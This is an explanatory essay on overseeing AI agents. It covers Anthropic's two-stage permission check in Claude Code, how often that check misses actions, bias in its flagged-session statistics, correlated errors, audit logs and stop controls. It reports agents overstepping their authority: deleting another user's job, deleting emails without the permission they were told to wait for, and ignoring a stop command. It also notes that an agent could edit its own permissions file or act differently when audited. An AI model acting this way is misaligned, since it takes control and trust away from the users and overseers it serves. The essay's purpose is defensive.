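Researchers at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon found that agents exceeded their users' authority in 19.2% of test runs, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). Instructing an agent to stay within its limits may not be enough, so its software has to enforce them. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, lets agents read freely and edit files in the user's project folders, but asks before they write anywhere else in the user's home directory. It does this partly because an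 agent could otherwise edit the file that sets its own permissions.

Few actions may need to stop for human review. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible. But two of the eight steps in the invoice task are irreversible, so a firm can't assume that its own share will be that low. The estimate also relied on Claude classifying actions individually, which could miss reversible actions that together do something irreversible. For example, if an agent corrects a ledger entry and deletes the backup, the correction can't be undone.

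### Anthropic's automated check

Claude Code's auto mode combines this kind of routing with a model that judges the riskier actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) explains that actions which only read information go ahead. Edits to files inside the user's project also go ahead, because version control usually keeps the old copies. Most other actions, including system commands and changes outside the project, go to the model.

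The model works in two stages. The first decides quickly and leans towards blocking. The second reasons more carefully about the actions the first would block, much as a clerk rechecks doubtful pairs in record linkage. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
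|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more of the bad actions through. The 17% is a rough estimate, because with 52 cases the true figure could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to overwrite the project's shared history, and a manager who asks an agent to sort out an invoice has not agreed to a new bank account.

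One of the incidents behind the check was a record linkage error. A user asked an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on shared computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job might have belonged to someone else. A linkage system would have sent a match this doubtful to a clerk.

When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or stops if no user is present.

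The limit matters because every retry gives a bad action another chance to get through. If the check misses 17% of dangerous attempts and its misses are independent, an agent that makes three attempts has a 43% chance of getting at least one past it. The real chance is probably lower because repeated attempts are usually alike. False alarms alone would rarely trigger the limit, since at a rate of 0.4%, the chance of three independent ones in a row is about one in 16 million. Three blocks therefore usually mean that the agent is persisting with something or that the check keeps wrongly blocking the same legitimate action, and either is a good reason to involve a person.

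Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Why the flagged sessions are not a trial

Anthropic compared flagged sessions from May and June 2026 and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. All came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant a severity score of at least 7, comparable to deleting rows from a live database. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

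Users chose between the automated check and manual approval instead of being assigned at random. People working on live databases might have preferred manual approval because their work was riskier, which would have raised the figure for manual approval even if both methods were equally safe.

Flagging can also distort the comparison between methods. Suppose there are 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 automated ones, and 24 of each contain serious harm. If the safety systems flag 381 manual sessions and 1,000 automated ones, including every harmful session in both groups, the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions will be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for automated, even though the two methods are equally safe.

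Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it graded, so readers also can't calculate a margin of error. A better test would randomly assign new users to either method, then grade a random sample of all their sessions without telling the grader which method each session used. The existing comparison is a reason to run that trial, but it can't show how much harm the automated check prevents.

### Errors that arrive together

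The audit calculations for record linkage treat the sampled cases as independent. An agent's actions are not, because one misunderstanding can affect a whole session. When cases come in groups of *m*, an approximate formula for the number of independent cases that they are worth is

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where *n* is the number of cases and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same group. If a firm checks 3,000 actions from 100 sessions of 30 actions each, and ρ is 0.2, they are worth only about 440 independent actions. Finding no errors would then show an error rate below about 0.7%, not 0.1%. Chatrath and colleagues recommend calculating confidence limits at the level of the patient, customer or other group for this reason. A firm should sample whole sessions.

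A fault can also affect many agents at once if they share a model, a set of instructions or a supplier list. Suppose a firm's agents make 1,000 payments a day with an average error rate of 0.1%, or one error a day. If errors are independent, the firm will almost never have ten or more in a day. But the same average could come from a shared fault that makes all 1,000 payments wrong on one day in every thousand.

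An audit would probably miss the shared fault. If the firm checks 50 payments a day for 60 days, it has a 94% chance of finding no errors, because the fault probably won't occur in that time. If errors were independent, the chance of finding none in those 3,000 checks would be 5%. The firm can reduce the danger by limiting the total that all its agents can pay in an hour, and by trying a new model on a few agents first. Both measures work even if nobody has foreseen the fault.

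An error can also spread when one agent passes work to another. If one agent tells a second to pay an invoice, the second may treat the instruction as if it came from the manager. Claude Code therefore checks a task when one agent delegates it, while it can still compare the task with the user's request. It checks the second agent's actions again when the work comes back.

### When the agent's account is unreliable

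Unlike a census record, an agent can explain why its action is safe, and the explanation may be wrong. Anthropic's check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that these explanations can't lead to a bad decision. Including the explanations and the results of earlier commands made the check worse at catching actions that overstepped the user's instructions. Without this information, however, the check sometimes can't determine where a detail came from, such as the name of a job that the user never mentioned.

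In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that allow people to monitor AI agents are weakening. A reviewer should therefore rely on evidence that the agent did not write. For a payment, the reviewer should check the original invoice, the bank's record and the ledger's history of changes, and use the agent's summary only to decide where to look.

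If the firm marks sessions for audit in advance, the agent may detect signs of this and behave differently. The firm can avoid this problem by drawing the audit sample after the sessions have finished, provided the records are complete.

### Logs, undo and authority to stop

Several linkage practices still work for agents. A firm can choose its thresholds on one set of tasks and test them on another. It can also audit each route separately, including actions that went ahead without review, those that a check allowed, and those that a person approved. It should also audit some blocked actions to see how often blocking was a mistake. If it changes the model, the tools or the type of task, it needs new runs.

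The audit results can then determine how much freedom an agent gets. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval requirements only when agents have shown that they are reliable. A firm might begin by requiring human approval for every payment, and later let agents release payments under £100 on their own once a large enough random sample of these has shown a low error rate.

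Agents also need three things that a linkage can largely do without. The first is a log of every action, including its time and details, who or what approved it, and the model version. The payment system or other software should write the log, and the agent should not be able to edit it.

The second is a way to undo mistakes. Keeping old versions of records makes most edits reversible, and delaying some payments can make them reversible too. If the bank holds each payment until the next morning, a clerk can cancel a wrong one the afternoon before. The delay helps only if someone checks the payments before the bank releases them.

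The third is a person with the authority and the means to stop the agent. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but to wait for permission before acting. SmarterArticles reports that the instruction to wait appears to have dropped out of the agent's working memory as it processed a large inbox, and the agent began deleting emails. Yue used a phone to tell it to stop, but it carried on until Yue ran to the computer.

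A stop control should therefore work from anywhere and without the agent's cooperation. Withdrawing the agent's access to the bank and the email system would do this. The control should also cover every agent that might share the fault. Stopping an agent can leave a task half finished, such as an invoice marked as paid in the ledger when no payment was sent, so whoever stops the agent needs the log to see which steps to complete and which to reverse. A firm should practise this on test invoices before it lets an agent make real payments.
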